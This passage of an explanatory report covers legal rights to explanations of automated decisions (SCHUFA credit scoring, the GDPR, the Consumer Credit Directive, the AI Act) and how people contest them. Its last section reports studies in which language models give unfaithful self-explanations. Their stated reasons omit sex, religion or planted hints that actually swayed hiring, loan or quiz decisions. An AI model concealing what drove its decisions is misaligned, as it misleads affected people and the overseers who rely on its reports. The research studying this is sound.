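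The Dresden court still has to determine whether each score affected a decision, and whether SCHUFA sent the "base score", 20.22 per cent in the first case, to anyone else. SCHUFA maintains that it calculates the base score only to inform the person concerned. If that is true, the duty to explain does not cover it. The claimants have to replace two phrases that the Federal Court found too vague, the criteria that influence the score "most strongly" and the score's "informative value". The Dresden court will then have to decide how precisely SCHUFA must describe its weights.

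The Federal Court also held that the GDPR does not entitle applicants to be told how scientifically reliable a scoring model is. An applicant can therefore learn how SCHUFA reached a score without learning whether people with that score usually repay. The ruling excludes much of what a system-level justification would contain, which makes the right less useful to someone who accepts every fact in their file but thinks the score is a poor predictor.

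Hubrig objects that people must suffer a concrete disadvantage before they can examine the system, and that this reduces a right to control one's data to a way of limiting damage afterwards. This is a real drawback for somebody planning to apply for a mortgage, who would like to understand their score before the bank turns them down, while they can still correct a misunderstanding. But for people who have already been turned down, the presumption probably helps more than a broader right that they could rarely prove applied to them.

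German law has also changed since SCHUFA wrote the letters. Hubrig notes that a new provision on scoring in the Federal Data Protection Act applies from 20 November 2026, and that SCHUFA has been moving since the spring to a score with twelve criteria. Bitkom (2026), the German digital industry association, criticised a draft of the new provision, § 37a, because it banned the use of address data without exception. Such a ban would remove the postcode from the calculation, which no explanation could do, and so help the applicant whose postcode lowered the score.

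### Three European rights to an explanation

Two newer EU laws also give people a right to an explanation. Article 18(8) of the Consumer Credit Directive applies only to lending, while Article 86 of the EU AI Act covers several kinds of high-risk system, including those that assess people's creditworthiness.

| | GDPR, Article 15(1)(h) | Consumer Credit Directive, Article 18(8) | AI Act, Article 86 |
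|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | A solely automated decision with legal or similarly significant effects | A creditworthiness assessment that involves automated processing of personal data | A decision that uses a listed high-risk system's output, has legal or similarly significant effects, and in the person's view harms their health, safety or fundamental rights |
| Who explains | Whoever made the automated decision, which can be a credit agency | The lender | The organisation using the system |
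| Content | The procedure and principles actually applied to the person's data | The assessment, the logic and risks of the automated processing, and its significance and effects on the decision | The system's role in the procedure and the main elements of the decision |
| Date | Since 25 May 2018 | From 20 November 2026 | General date 2 August 2026, but most high-risk rules for listed systems start on 2 December 2027 |

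The directive gives refused borrowers a right to an explanation in the widest range of cases. The processing does not have to be solely automated, so a lender cannot avoid the duty by having an employee approve the model's result. The borrower can also state their point of view and ask the lender to review both the assessment and the decision. The directive takes effect through national laws, which member states had to adopt by 20 November 2025. Germany missed that deadline, and the Bundestag's *Beschlussempfehlung und Bericht des Ausschusses für Recht und Verbraucherschutz* (2026), a committee report on the German bill, dates from April 2026.

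Article 86 also applies when a person makes the final decision using a system's output. It requires an explanation of both the system's role and the main elements of the decision. If a loan officer refused an application because of the score and the applicant's existing debts, a letter that explained only the score would omit the debts. The duty comes a little closer to requiring the organisation's full reasons, though it still does not require good ones. Article 86 applies only where EU law does not already provide the same right, so it should matter less in lending than in areas without their own rules.

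It is hard to establish when Article 86 starts to apply. EU legislators postponed many of the AI Act's rules in July 2026. The opening passages of the amending regulation, the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), attribute the postponement to late technical standards and delays in setting up national authorities, which had made compliance more burdensome than expected. The European Parliament's briefing *AI Act* (2025), updated in October 2026, gives 2 December 2027 as the new date for high-risk systems listed in Annex III, which include credit scoring.

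But SRD Rechtsanwälte's *Digital Omnibus AI* describes the postponed requirements as those in Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III. Article 86 is in Chapter IX, so the general date of 2 August 2026 may still apply to it. However, Article 86 covers only high-risk systems, and the rules for classifying them are in one of the postponed sections, so an organisation could argue that no listed system formally counts as high-risk until December 2027. Until a court or the legislators settle this, a refused borrower would do better to rely on the GDPR or the directive.

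### A letter to the loan applicant

The lender in the loan example uses its own two-feature model. If no employee took part in the decision, Article 15(1)(h) applies directly, and the following letter would probably pass the Court's test.

> We refused your loan application on 3 November. A computer program made the decision, and no employee reviewed it. The program used only two facts about you: your income is in our low band, and our records show that you missed payments on 4 March and 4 April. You scored 30 points, and we approve loans at 55 or more. Someone with a high income and no missed payments scores 70. A low income alone takes off 10 points and missed payments alone take off 20, but having both takes off 40. With the same income and no missed payments, you would have scored 60 and we would have approved your loan. With a high income and the same missed payments, you would have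 scored 50 and we would still have refused it. If you think our records are wrong or you disagree with the decision, please write to us. An employee with the power to change it will consider what you tell us.

This is much more than a US lender has to send, since a US lender might only have to send the words "missed payments". The applicant can check the two dates against a bank statement. They can also see that missed payments count against them more than they would against a richer person, and object to that. Like the table of scores, the letter does not justify the difference.

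Article 18(8) would require another sentence about the risks of using the program. The lender could write, "The program has no information about why you missed the payments, so it may turn down people who would have repaid." This would help the applicant more than a general warning that automated systems can make mistakes, because it suggests explaining the missed payments to the employee who reviews the case.

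The letter also reveals the entire model, since two features with two values each allow only four scores. Few lenders would have to disclose that much. A lender whose model has 50 features could list the data it used, describe how the most important features worked together for the applicant, and give a few counterfactuals.

### Whether explanation methods can meet the test

For a complicated model, the lender would depend on technical methods to write that letter. In *How Should AI Decisions Be Explained?* (2024), Fresz, Dubovitskaya and colleagues compared such methods with three areas of European law: the GDPR, the duties of company directors and others who must check advice before relying on it, and the law on product safety and liability. Each area required explanations with different properties, which existing methods did not fully provide. The main weaknesses were in matching the model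 accurately and in indicating how uncertain the explanations were.

Bordt, Finck and colleagues argued in *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve Their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts* (2022) that methods which explain a model after the fact are a poor way to meet legal transparency duties when the company and the affected person have opposing interests. The company can then pick whichever explanation suits it. This concern applies more to a refused applicant than to an engineer, who has no reason to deceive themselves about their own model.

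The Court's phrase about procedures "actually applied" helps compare the methods. Shapley values divide the applicant's 40 lost points into 15 for income and 25 for missed payments, but the model never deducted those amounts, so a letter that presented them as the lender's procedure would be wrong. LIME has a similar problem because it reports the weights of a simple substitute model fitted around one applicant. Both methods can still help a lender identify which facts to mention, provided the letter does not present their figures as steps in the decision.

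Counterfactuals are more accurate, because the lender tests them on the real model, but they are less complete. The Court's test therefore favours combining a full list of the data, a short description of the method and several tested counterfactuals. All of this is easier to provide with a model that people can read.

The German requirement to explain how types of data are weighted against one another suits scorecards and logistic regression but is harder to apply to a neural network. Logistic regression is a standard scoring method that adds up weighted features and converts the total into a probability. In the two-feature loan model, missed payments have no single weight, because their effect depends on income. The lender can truthfully tell this applicant that clearing the missed payments would have added 30 points. A court that insisted on one general weight would push the lender to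 give a false explanation.

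## A student accused of cheating: reasons that could overturn a decision

The Court of Justice requires explanations that help people contest automated decisions, but it has not said what evidence should lead a decision-maker to reverse one. *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability* (Freiesleben, Meding and König, 2026) proposes an answer, using a student accused of cheating as one example. Recourse is little use to a student who did nothing wrong, because the student has nothing to change. The student needs grounds for getting the accusation withdrawn.

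### When an accusation is wrong

Suppose a school uses software to estimate the probability that a student cheated on an online exam, based on features such as typing speed and how closely the answers resemble a chatbot's. The school accuses anyone whose estimate is above 50 per cent. A real school should demand much more certainty, but 50 per cent keeps the arithmetic simple.

Freiesleben and colleagues measure the school's decision against two standards. A normatively correct decision matches the truth: the school accuses the student if the student cheated, and otherwise does not. An epistemically correct decision matches what accurate data would warrant, given the risk of error the school has accepted. It follows the rule

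accuse if p(x) > τ

where x stands for the student's true features, p(x) is the real proportion of cheats among students with those features, and τ is the threshold. The school knows neither x nor p. Its actual decision relies on the data it has on file, x̃, and the software's estimate, p̂:

accuse if p̂(x̃) > τ

In the following invented cases, the software gives an estimate of 72 per cent and the school accuses the student.

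| Did the student cheat? | Probability that accurate data support | What is wrong with the accusation |
|---|---|---|
| No | 70% | It is false, although the evidence supports it |
| No | 20% | It is false, and the evidence does not support it |
| Yes | 20% | It is true, but the evidence does not support it |

The innocent student whom the software rated 70 per cent likely to have cheated is in the hardest position, because the software worked correctly. Among 100 students with the same data, 30 are innocent, and the school chose a threshold that accuses all 100. *Transparency as design publicity* argues that an organisation can justify making predictions that will often be wrong, but that a gap remains in justifying the individual decisions. A school might be able to defend its error rate to parents in general, but that would justify the system as a whole and give this student no reason to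 accept the accusation.

Both standards come from the school's own aims. A student might also argue that using a chatbot shouldn't count as cheating, or that 50 per cent is far too low, but Freiesleben and colleagues leave such objections aside. They point out that most disputes end in negotiation without reaching a court, and that in negotiation it helps to hold decision-makers to principles they already accept.

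### What an explanation can reveal

Many researchers hope that explanations will expose wrong decisions. *The Intuitive Appeal of Explainable Machines* (Selbst and Barocas, 2018) examines how this is supposed to work. An explanation only describes what a model does, and people then use their intuition to judge whether that behavior makes sense. In a well-known case, a model learned that pneumonia patients with asthma were less likely to die. Anyone who knew a little about asthma could see something was wrong. The pattern in the data was real, but arose because these patients went to hospital earlier and got faster treatment.

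Freiesleben and colleagues tested how much this approach can help someone who wants a decision reversed. They combined three common-sense expectations with three explanation methods, assuming the expectations were correct.

People expect similar cases to get the same decision, and a counterfactual can show that they don't. A model the researchers trained on German credit records refused an applicant who asked to borrow 1,344, but would have approved a request for 1,382. People also expect more incriminating evidence to raise the estimated probability of guilt, and LIME can show when such evidence lowers it instead. People expect certain facts to be enough to settle a case, too. They can compare those facts with an Anchor, a set of conditions that nearly always leads the model to the same decision in similar cases, whatever the other features are.

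If an explanation conflicts with a correct expectation, the model is wrong somewhere nearby. But the refused borrower cannot tell whether the mistake was refusing 1,344 or approving 1,382. Freiesleben and colleagues built a small model to show that the decision can be right in all three situations. In a version adapted to the exam, the only feature is x, the text's resemblance to a chatbot's, which runs from 0 to 1. The real probability of cheating is also x. The software's estimate is 2x when x is below 0.5, and 2 − 2x otherwise, so it accuses students whose x is between about 0.25 and 0.75, when it should accuse those above 0.5.

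| Method | The student's x | What the student learns | Where the software is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counterfactual | 0.70 | At 0.76, the school would not have accused me | At 0.76, it clears a student it should accuse |
| LIME | 0.60 | More resemblance lowers the estimate | At 0.55, it estimates 0.90 instead of 0.55 |
| Anchor | 0.55 | Everyone between 0.25 and 0.75 gets accused | At 0.49, it accuses a student it should clear |

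All three students have found a real fault, but the evidence still supports accusing each of them. The LIME result is the weakest of the three because every decision within 0.1 of that student is correct, even though the probabilities are wrong. Nearly all models make mistakes somewhere, so the school could admit the fault and keep the accusation.

The argument about Anchors depends on the student not being covered by the rule that would clear them, which here applies only to values below 0.5. If a sound rule covered the student's case, the accusation would be unsupported regardless of what the software calculated. But then the rule would be the student's evidence, and the Anchor would add nothing.

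These results are consistent with Selbst and Barocas, who wrote that intuition catches obviously good and bad patterns but gives little help with strange ones. If the pneumonia model had relied on skin cancer instead of asthma, even a doctor might not have known what to think. They therefore recommended documenting how and why people built a model. A student could learn a lot from such documents, including whether the "cheats" in the training records had confessed or teachers had only accused them. If teachers had only accused them, the software learned to predict accusations rather than cheating.

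An explanation can also help a student find better evidence. A student who learns that sudden bursts of text raised the estimate might realise that dictation software produced them. The student would still have to prove that they used the software.

### Equally good models that disagree

The first kind of evidence that Freiesleben and colleagues think can justify reversing a decision comes from other models. Developers make many choices when they train a model, some deliberate, such as the type of model, and some arbitrary, such as the random numbers from which training starts. Different choices can produce models that are about equally accurate overall but disagree about particular people. Rudin saw this abundance of good models as a reason to expect a readable one among them, but it also gives an accused student a reason to doubt the model the school used.

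Suppose the developer trains 100 models in the same way on the same records, and 60 would accuse the student while 40 would not. If the evidence supports an accusation, 40 models are wrong, and if it doesn't, 60 are. Either way, at least 40 per cent of the models misjudge this student. In general,

probability that a randomly chosen model is wrong about this person ≥ the smaller of the two shares

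provided that the data are accurate. The school cannot dismiss the disagreement unless it has a good reason to think its own model is better than the rest. The models tend to split when all their estimates are close to the threshold, or when the estimates are scattered widely on both sides of it.

The models' disagreement shows that the outcome depended on an arbitrary choice, which is a good reason not to punish anyone on the software's output alone. It cannot show by itself that an accusation is probably mistaken, because the bound can never exceed 50 per cent. The 40 per cent is also not the probability that this accusation is wrong, because if the evidence does support accusing the student, the school's model is among the 60 that are right. Agreement among the models would not prove the accusation right, since models trained on the same faulty records can all make the same mistake.

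### Wrong data

An error in the student's file can be a much clearer reason to reverse the decision. Suppose the student took 90 minutes to finish the exam, but the software lost its connection and recorded 9. The student asks the school to run the software again with the correct time, and the estimate falls from 72 to 35 per cent.

Freiesleben and colleagues call this "what-if" access, which lets people try a limited number of alternative inputs. They prove that if the model is epistemically correct and the true data would reverse its decision, the original decision was epistemically wrong. An accused student can argue from the assumption that the software is reliable, odd as that may seem, because a school that rejects the new result has to explain why it trusted the old one.

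### Facts the software never considered

A student may also have evidence that the software cannot use, such as handwritten notes, early drafts or a version history that shows the text growing over several hours. Freiesleben and colleagues call such facts overruling evidence if considering them would change the decision. They appeal to the Principle of Total Evidence, which the philosopher Rudolf Carnap discussed in 1947. Under this principle, beliefs should rest on all the available evidence.

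A version history could clear the innocent student whose data supported a 70 per cent probability of cheating. Suppose that, of 100 students with the same data, 27 of the 30 innocent ones can produce a full history and 7 of the 70 cheats have faked one. Only about 21 per cent of the students with a history cheated (7 of 34), so the school should not accuse them. Considering the histories reduces the school's mistakes from 30 innocent students accused to 10 mistakes in total, made up of 3 innocent students accused and 7 cheats missed.

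Freiesleben and colleagues prove that additional evidence never increases the expected number of mistakes if the school makes the best possible use of it. The result holds for a simple count of mistakes when the threshold is 50 per cent. A threshold of 90 per cent implies that one false accusation is as bad as nine missed cheats, so a school using that threshold would have to count each false accusation as nine mistakes for the result to hold.

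In practice, no school knows how many cheaters fake a version history, so the student has to argue that the history matters, and a teacher has to judge how much. Some innocent students will have no drafts to show because they wrote the whole answer in one go.

### Whether EU law gives access to this evidence

Freiesleben and colleagues argue that the GDPR already gives people rights to all this evidence, at least when a decision is fully automated. The argument is strongest for overlooked facts, because Article 22(3) lets people express their point of view. It is also strong for wrong data, because people can inspect their personal data and, under recital 71, organisations should correct inaccuracies. What-if access requires a broader reading of the right to an explanation, but it fits the Court of Justice's suggestion in CK's case that a credit agency could explain how different data would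 have changed the result.

The argument is weakest for disagreement between models. Freiesleben and colleagues rely on the duty in recital 71 to minimise the risk of errors. But the Court requires an explanation of the procedure "actually applied", and the school never applied the other 99 models. Germany's Federal Court of Justice has since held that people have no right to learn how scientifically reliable a scoring model is. Disagreement about one person is not quite the same as general reliability, so a court could still accept the argument.

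A school can avoid Article 22 by having a teacher make the real decision. The student could still ask to see the data, and might find it easier to get the teacher to look at the drafts.

### Enough evidence for a review

It is a lot to ask someone who has just received a decision to prove that it should be reversed. Huang and Grote (2026), in *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability*, argue that people can contest a decision once they have information that supports a demand to revoke it. They require only enough evidence to trigger a review, not to overturn the decision, which means showing a serious possibility of error. By that standard, a 60 to 40 split between models should be enough for the student to get a review, even though it does not settle whether the student cheated.

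Huang and Grote also value counterfactuals more, arguing that "If you had been white, you would have been offered an interview" can be enough by itself to contest a rejection, because race is not an acceptable reason. This is compatible with the theorems, which concern whether a decision is accurate, not whether it is discriminatory. If the school's software would have cleared the same exam from a native English speaker, the student should get a review, whether or not they cheated.

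An organisation that sends a single counterfactual will often leave out the one a person needs to contest the decision. Huang and Grote discuss Kyle Behm, a job applicant with bipolar disorder who failed employers' personality tests. To contest the rejections, he needed to know that a better test result would have got him an interview. He also had to show that his illness had affected the result and was irrelevant to the job, and no counterfactual could tell him either of those things.

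In an invented case, a hospital's model predicts that Yaojun is at high risk of chronic fatigue because he is vegan. Vegan diets often contain little iron, so the prediction is reasonable for most vegans. But Yaojun has thalassemia, a blood disorder that tends to cause excess iron. The counterfactual "If you were not vegan, your predicted risk would not be high" helps him only if he knows enough medicine to see why the link between a vegan diet and fatigue doesn't apply to him.

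Counterfactuals are also an inefficient way to find simple mistakes in the data. If a bank has recorded Aisha's debts incorrectly, she would find the error more easily if the bank showed her the file.

### Letting people question the model

Huang and Grote propose letting people affected by a decision test a limited number of counterfactuals of their own. The accused student could ask what the software would have estimated with slower typing, without the bursts of text, or with a different first language. This would prevent the school from choosing only the counterfactuals that suit it.

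A small number of queries can easily miss discrimination. Huang and Grote point out that a model might favor white men but not white women or other men. With ten yes-or-no characteristics that a decision-maker should ignore, there are 1,023 combinations to test.

People may also not know what to ask. Huang and Grote compare them to a patient with a headache who knows everything about their own life except which part is causing the pain. They suggest providing case workers, who would know the software, the law and earlier disputes, and could help people choose their queries. *Humans in the contestability loop designing for social counselors*, a study of counsellors who help people challenge administrative decisions, offers some support for this. The counsellors wanted both information about the procedure and tools for exploring a model's predictions, and the researchers concluded that human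 help remained crucial.

Queries also pose risks for the decision-maker, because they can reveal private information or allow outsiders to reconstruct the model. If the software were a scorecard with 50 yes-or-no features, five students who each changed a different ten features, one at a time, could work out the points for all 50 by sharing their results. If the software reported only whether the decision would change, outsiders would learn less, but so would an innocent student.

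Huang and Grote also warn that people can use what they learn to manipulate the system, and that already privileged people are best placed to do so. This matters more for a cheating detector than for a loan model, because cheats could use queries to learn how to escape detection. A school could reduce the risk by allowing queries only after an accusation and having a case worker run them.

### Arguing from the school's own rules

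Clément Henin and Daniel Le Métayer's Algocate (2021) lets people contest a decision by appealing to stated norms. Freiesleben and colleagues describe it as an interactive tool that produces evidence for and against a decision. Aler Tubella, Theodorou and colleagues point out in *Contestable Black Boxes* (2020) that explaining a decision does not show whether it followed the relevant rules, a gap that appealing to norms fills.

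Suppose a school treats close resemblance to another student's answer as evidence of copying, unless both students used a phrase from the teacher's handout. A student who finds the phrase in the handout has a reason that anybody can check without knowing how the software works. This kind of reason comes closer to justifying the output than a probability does, because it concerns what should count against a student.

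Freiesleben and colleagues accept the idea but think it is hard to put into practice. Somebody has to write out all the norms in formal logic and rank the possible arguments by strength. The handout rule is easy to write, but it is much harder to decide in advance whether a version history should outweigh a strong resemblance to a chatbot's text, or what to do if part of the history is missing. A school could avoid much of this work by publishing its main rules in ordinary language and letting a person weigh them, although different teachers might then reach different conclusions.

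### Who has to prove what

Huang and Grote say that when a decision is contested, the person it affects has to detect the error, while developers and decision-makers have to show that the model is reliable in general. Freiesleben and colleagues likewise expect individuals to present the evidence for a reversal. This is hard to accept when a student is accused of cheating, because the school is making the accusation and holds most of the evidence needed to check it.

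| Evidence | What the school has to provide | What the student can supply |
|---|---|---|
| Disagreement between models | Results from a set of equally good models | Almost nothing |
| Wrong data | The file and a new run of the software | The correct facts, with some proof |
| Overlooked facts | Someone willing to consider them | Notes, drafts or a version history |

A fairer process would require the student to provide only enough evidence to trigger a review, and the school would then have to prove its case. Neither side should have to prove what only the other can find out. A lay person can correct a file or produce a draft, but cannot train 100 models. The developer could train them once for all its customers, because Freiesleben and colleagues want the set of models chosen without reference to any one person's data. Training them would be expensive, since each model would also have to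 meet the same standards of fairness, but it would cost much less than repeating the work for every accusation.

A student who has evidence against a decision also needs someone to consider it. Pursuit's *What is the law when AI makes the 'decisions'?* (2021) describes how the UK exam regulator Ofqual used an algorithm to set students' final grades in 2020, after the pandemic prevented exams. A major criticism was that students had no way to appeal. After protests, the authorities dropped the algorithmic grades and used teachers' assessments instead.

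Freiesleben and colleagues suggest that it may be wrong to automate a decision at all if decision-makers cannot support people who want to contest it. This seems right for accusations of cheating. A school that cannot show students their data, rerun the software and have someone read their drafts could still use the detector to choose which students a teacher should talk to, but it should not treat the result as a finding of guilt.

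## A language model rejects a job applicant: whether its written reasons moved the decision

A language model that screens job applications can write the reasons for its decisions itself, whereas a cheating detector gives a school a probability and a person has to put the reasons into words. Suppose an employer gives a model an advertisement for a bookkeeper and an applicant's CV, and asks whether to interview the applicant. The model answers no and adds, "The applicant has no experience of running a payroll." This is a self-explanation, an explanation that a language model writes of its own output. The applicant can understand it, compare it with the CV and argue about whether a bookkeeper needs payroll experience. But neither the applicant nor the employer can tell from reading it whether the missing experience affected the decision.

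### How models came to write reasons

Researchers first taught models to write reasons by having them imitate people's. *e-SNLI* (Camburu, Rocktäschel and colleagues, 2018) used 570,000 pairs of sentences. For each pair, a model had to decide whether the first sentence implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. The researchers had 6,325 online workers explain the correct answers. For example, a sentence about an adult holding a stick contradicts one about an empty-handed adult, and the explanation is that holding a stick means using one's hands.

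One of their models chose an answer and then wrote an explanation for it. About 84 per cent of its answers were right, but when the researchers checked the explanations for 80 right answers, they judged only 35 per cent correct. In another design, one network wrote the explanation first and a second network chose the answer from that explanation alone, so the answer had to depend on it. Accuracy fell to about 82 per cent, but 64 per cent of the explanations checked were correct. However, "correct" meant only that an explanation gave good reasons for the answer. A correct explanation did not show why the first network had written it.

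Today's language models learn from large amounts of human text and will explain a decision when asked. Many also write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer, and developers train reasoning models to do this at length. Unlike the second network of 2018, these models still have the whole CV as input when they produce an answer. The applicant's name could affect the answer directly, or it could affect which reasons the model writes down.

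Such reasons can be fluent but unfaithful, because models learn to explain by imitating people, as the model that added 36 and 59 did. A screening model's training text includes many explanations of why employers reject applicants, and few mention the applicant's sex. If developers also train the model not to write offensive things, a prejudice may disappear from its explanations but still affect its decisions.

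### Changing one fact

Without looking inside the model, researchers can test whether its written reasons affected its decision. They change one fact in the input, see whether the decision changes, and check whether the explanation had named that fact. When fixed rules produced the refusal and the model only explains it, researchers can compare the explanation with the rules, but when the model also makes the decision, they have to experiment because there are no fixed rules to compare its explanation with.

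In *Walk the Talk?*, Matton, Ness and colleagues (2025) asked GPT-3.5 which of two people was better qualified to be a nurse. One was a highly intelligent and compassionate 54-year-old man, and the other was a 26-year-old woman who enjoyed helping people and was good at solving problems. In 100 trials the model chose the woman 74 per cent of the time. When the researchers swapped the candidates' sexes and changed nothing else, it chose the 54-year-old, now a woman, 70 per cent of the time. Its explanations often cited age, skills and character, but never sex. One explanation for choosing the younger woman cited her problem-solving skills, and one for choosing the older woman cited her likely experience. Both are sensible reasons to prefer a nurse, so nobody would notice the problem from a single explanation.

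Miles Turpin and colleagues made this kind of test well known in 2023. They adapted 2,592 questions about social stereotypes. Each question describes two people and asks something that the description doesn't settle. They added weak evidence about each person, such as what that person was doing, so that a model could cite it while choosing according to a stereotype, and found that models did this.

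Matton and colleagues turned the idea into a score. For each concept in a question, such as sex or age, they measured its causal effect (CE), which is how much the model's answers shift when the concept changes. They also measured its explanation-implied effect (EE), the share of explanations that give the concept as an influence. The faithfulness of the explanations for a question x is the correlation between the two across all its concepts:

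F(x) = corr(CE, EE)

A score of 1 means explanations mention concepts in proportion to their effects. A score near 0 means the mentions are largely unrelated to the effects, and a negative score means explanations tend to mention the wrong concepts. The researchers used 30 of Turpin's questions and 30 from a medical licensing exam, and collected 50 answers to each version of each question.

| Model | Stereotype questions | Medical questions |
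|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.75 | 0.50 |
| GPT-4o | 0.56 | 0.34 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.62 | 0.30 |

These models are now old, and with so few questions the margins of error are too wide to rank them. The individual cases are more informative. In a question about a 19-year-old who collapsed at cheerleading practice, her mental state when she arrived at the hospital affected Claude's answers more than any other concept, but Claude never mentioned it in its explanations.

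Developers can also introduce a hidden influence on purpose. In one question, a rich man and a low-income man help at a bake sale, and the low-income man asks for help with the measurements. The models had to say who was "generally incompetent". They nearly always answered that they could not tell, and the two GPT models explained that the situation was ambiguous. When the researchers removed the references to wealth, the situation was just as ambiguous, but the GPT models often picked the man who had asked for help. The mention of wealth had made them cautious, probably because of safety training, and their explanations left this out.

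### Hidden influences on hiring

Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026), in *Biases in the Blind Spot*, ran a larger version of the test on 1,336 applications, each pairing a CV with a job description. A language model read a few of the applications and suggested facts that might influence a decision. It then wrote two versions of each CV, one that made the fact prominent and one that removed or reversed it, and seven other models decided whether to interview each version. The researchers counted a fact as a hidden influence if it shifted decisions in one direction more than chance would, and if no more than 30 per cent of the explanations cited it in cases where the decision changed.

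All seven models had at least one hidden influence. The effects, about 3 to 5 percentage points, favoured women, applicants with names associated with Black people and, in one model, Spanish speakers. A man rejected because of his sex has the same complaint as a woman rejected because of hers.

In one example from the study, the researchers gave Claude Sonnet 4 two loan applications that differed only in one sentence about the applicant's religion. The model refused one, citing debts that were too high for the income, and approved the other, citing good credit that outweighed the same debts. The refused applicant could have confirmed every figure in the explanation without discovering that religion had affected how much the debts counted. Across 2,500 applications, the model approved members of minority religions 3.7 percentage points more often, and it cited religion in only 12.4 per cent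 of the cases where the decision changed.

The study probably misses some hidden influences, because it counts a fact as cited even if the fact is mentioned only to be dismissed. If a model wrote "the applicant's sex played no part", the study would count sex as cited, even if changing the sex changed the decision. The averages also don't identify the people affected. If a model interviews women 4 percentage points more often than men, most rejected men would still have been rejected if they had been women.

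### Hints that reasoning models leave out

Reasoning models write down their working before they answer, but they also often leave out what influenced the answer. Yanda Chen and colleagues tested this in 2025 by adding hints to multiple-choice questions. When a hint changed the answer, they checked whether the written reasoning mentioned it. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) reports that Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25 per cent of these cases and DeepSeek-R1 in 39 per cent. Reasoning that left out the hint tended to be longer, so length is not a sign of honesty. When further training taught models to exploit hints more often, they mentioned doing so less than 2 per cent of the time.

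Young repeated the test on 12 reasoning models with public weights, using 498 questions and hints that all pointed to wrong answers. In 10,276 cases the model switched to the answer in the hint. The share of these cases in which its reasoning acknowledged the hint ranged from 39.7 to 89.9 per cent across models. Models acknowledged 79.4 per cent of the hints presented as coming from a stolen answer key, 53.9 per cent of those presented as a professor's opinion, and 35.5 per cent of those presented as the model's own answer from an earlier conversation. The professor's opinion is the most worrying of these for an employer, because a recruiter who adds "the manager wasn't keen on this one" to the instructions is giving the model the same kind of hint.

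These percentages depend heavily on how researchers run the test. DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8 per cent in this test instead of 39. Young attributes the difference to more explicit hints, a looser definition of acknowledgement and possible changes to the model. Two ways of judging the same 10,276 cases gave overall rates of 69.7 and 82.6 per cent.

An applicant would also normally see only the final answer, not the reasoning before it. A simple keyword search found signs of the hint in about 87.5 per cent of the reasoning texts but only 28.6 per cent of the answers. For OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93 per cent and zero. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) examines 10,506 cases from the same data and finds that reasoning and answer diverged in 55.4 per cent of them, with rates for individual models from 19.6 to 94.7 per cent. Brevity may explain some of this gap, since a multiple-choice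 answer needs little explanation. Still, an employer investigating a complaint should keep the full reasoning, because the final answer may omit an influence that the reasoning discusses.

### Whether an explanation helps predict other decisions

The tests so far look for particular failures. In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026) argue that tests with planted hints will become less informative as models stop following the hints. They start instead from the idea that a faithful explanation should help an observer predict what the model will do in similar cases. If a lack of payroll experience really led to the rejection, reading the explanation should help someone predict how the model would treat a similar applicant with that experience.

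They tested 18 models on 7,000 pairs of cases from seven collections of data, covering heart disease, diabetes, breast cancer, income, bank marketing, employees who might resign, and moral dilemmas. The two cases in a pair usually came from real records and differed in at most two features. Each test had four steps:

1. The model under test answers a question about the first case and explains its answer.
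2. A second model, the predictor, sees that answer but not the explanation, and predicts how the first model will answer the second case.
3. The predictor makes the prediction again, this time with the explanation.
4. The researchers give the second case to the model under test and check both predictions.

They call the result the normalised simulatability gain (NSG). If A₀ is the predictor's accuracy without explanations and A₁ its accuracy with them, then

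NSG = (A₁ − A₀) / (1 − A₀)

Suppose that explanations raise a predictor's accuracy from 0.70 to 0.79. The gain is 0.09 out of a possible 0.30, so the NSG is 0.09 / 0.30 = 0.30. The explanations reduced the predictor's mistakes from 30 cases in 100 to 21, a drop of 30 per cent. A perfect score is 1, and a negative score means that the explanations made the predictions worse.

Every model's explanations improved prediction, with gains of 11 to 37 per cent when averaged over five predictors. This is good evidence that self-explanations contain information about how a model decides. Part of the remaining gap is due to chance, because a model may give different answers to the same question. For Qwen3-32B, which scored 35.6 per cent, even a predictor that knew the model's most likely answer to every question could have reached only 77.8 per cent.

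An outsider's sensible guess about the reasons might help just as much as a model's own explanation, so Mayne and colleagues replaced each explanation with one by a model from another family that had given the same answer. The models' own explanations helped more for all five families, by 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points. For the GPT-5 family, the gain was 35.9 per cent with the models' own explanations and 31.7 per cent with other models'. The researchers conclude that models have some privileged knowledge of themselves. But the advantage is small, and most of the benefit came from information that another model could have supplied from the case and the answer, so an employer can't take a helpful explanation as proof that the model was reporting on itself.

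About 5 to 15 per cent of the explanations were so misleading that all five predictors made the wrong prediction after reading them. The rate was highest for the smallest models and about 6 to 9 per cent for the leading ones. In one moral dilemma, GPT-5.2 had to choose between letting a vehicle continue, which would kill four men, and swerving, which would kill four women. It chose to continue, explaining that the numbers were equal and that it would follow a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the sexes, the same principle required it to continue and kill the women, but it chose to swerve into the men. Claude Opus 4.5 did something similar.

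Explanations helped least with moral dilemmas, where the average gain was 6 per cent, compared with 42.8 per cent for diabetes. In the income data, changes in education and occupation were more likely to produce misleading explanations than changes in sex or race. This is consistent with the hidden influences that Arcuschin and colleagues found. If an applicant's sex changes only a few decisions in a hundred, an explanation that omits it can still predict nearly all the others, so a good NSG offers little reassurance to someone who suspects discrimination.

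### Supplying the missing fact

If a model rejects a bookkeeper for having no payroll experience, we can test whether that reason mattered by adding the experience to the CV and asking again. Rastogi (2026), in *Does a model's stated reason for rejecting a candidate do any work?*, ran this test with quiz questions whose candidates were mostly films and people, each described in a short profile. Each model chose an answer, then had to name the candidate it had ruled out and what that candidate's profile lacked.

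One question was which of two films had the director who died later. Llama-3.1-8B chose one film, and its written reason for rejecting the other, *The Hole in the Wall*, was that the profile didn't mention the director's death. Rastogi then added a sentence giving a date of death. The date was false, but it supplied the missing detail, and the model switched to *The Hole in the Wall*. Adding an irrelevant sentence of similar length did not change the model's choice.

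The overall results were less clear. The table counts the questions in which only one of the two added sentences made the model switch to the candidate it had rejected.

| Models and number of options | Only the missing fact worked | Only the irrelevant sentence worked |
|---|---|---|
| Three small models, four options | 25 | 7 |
| Three other models, four options | 10 | 6 |
| The first three models, six options | 32 | 15 |

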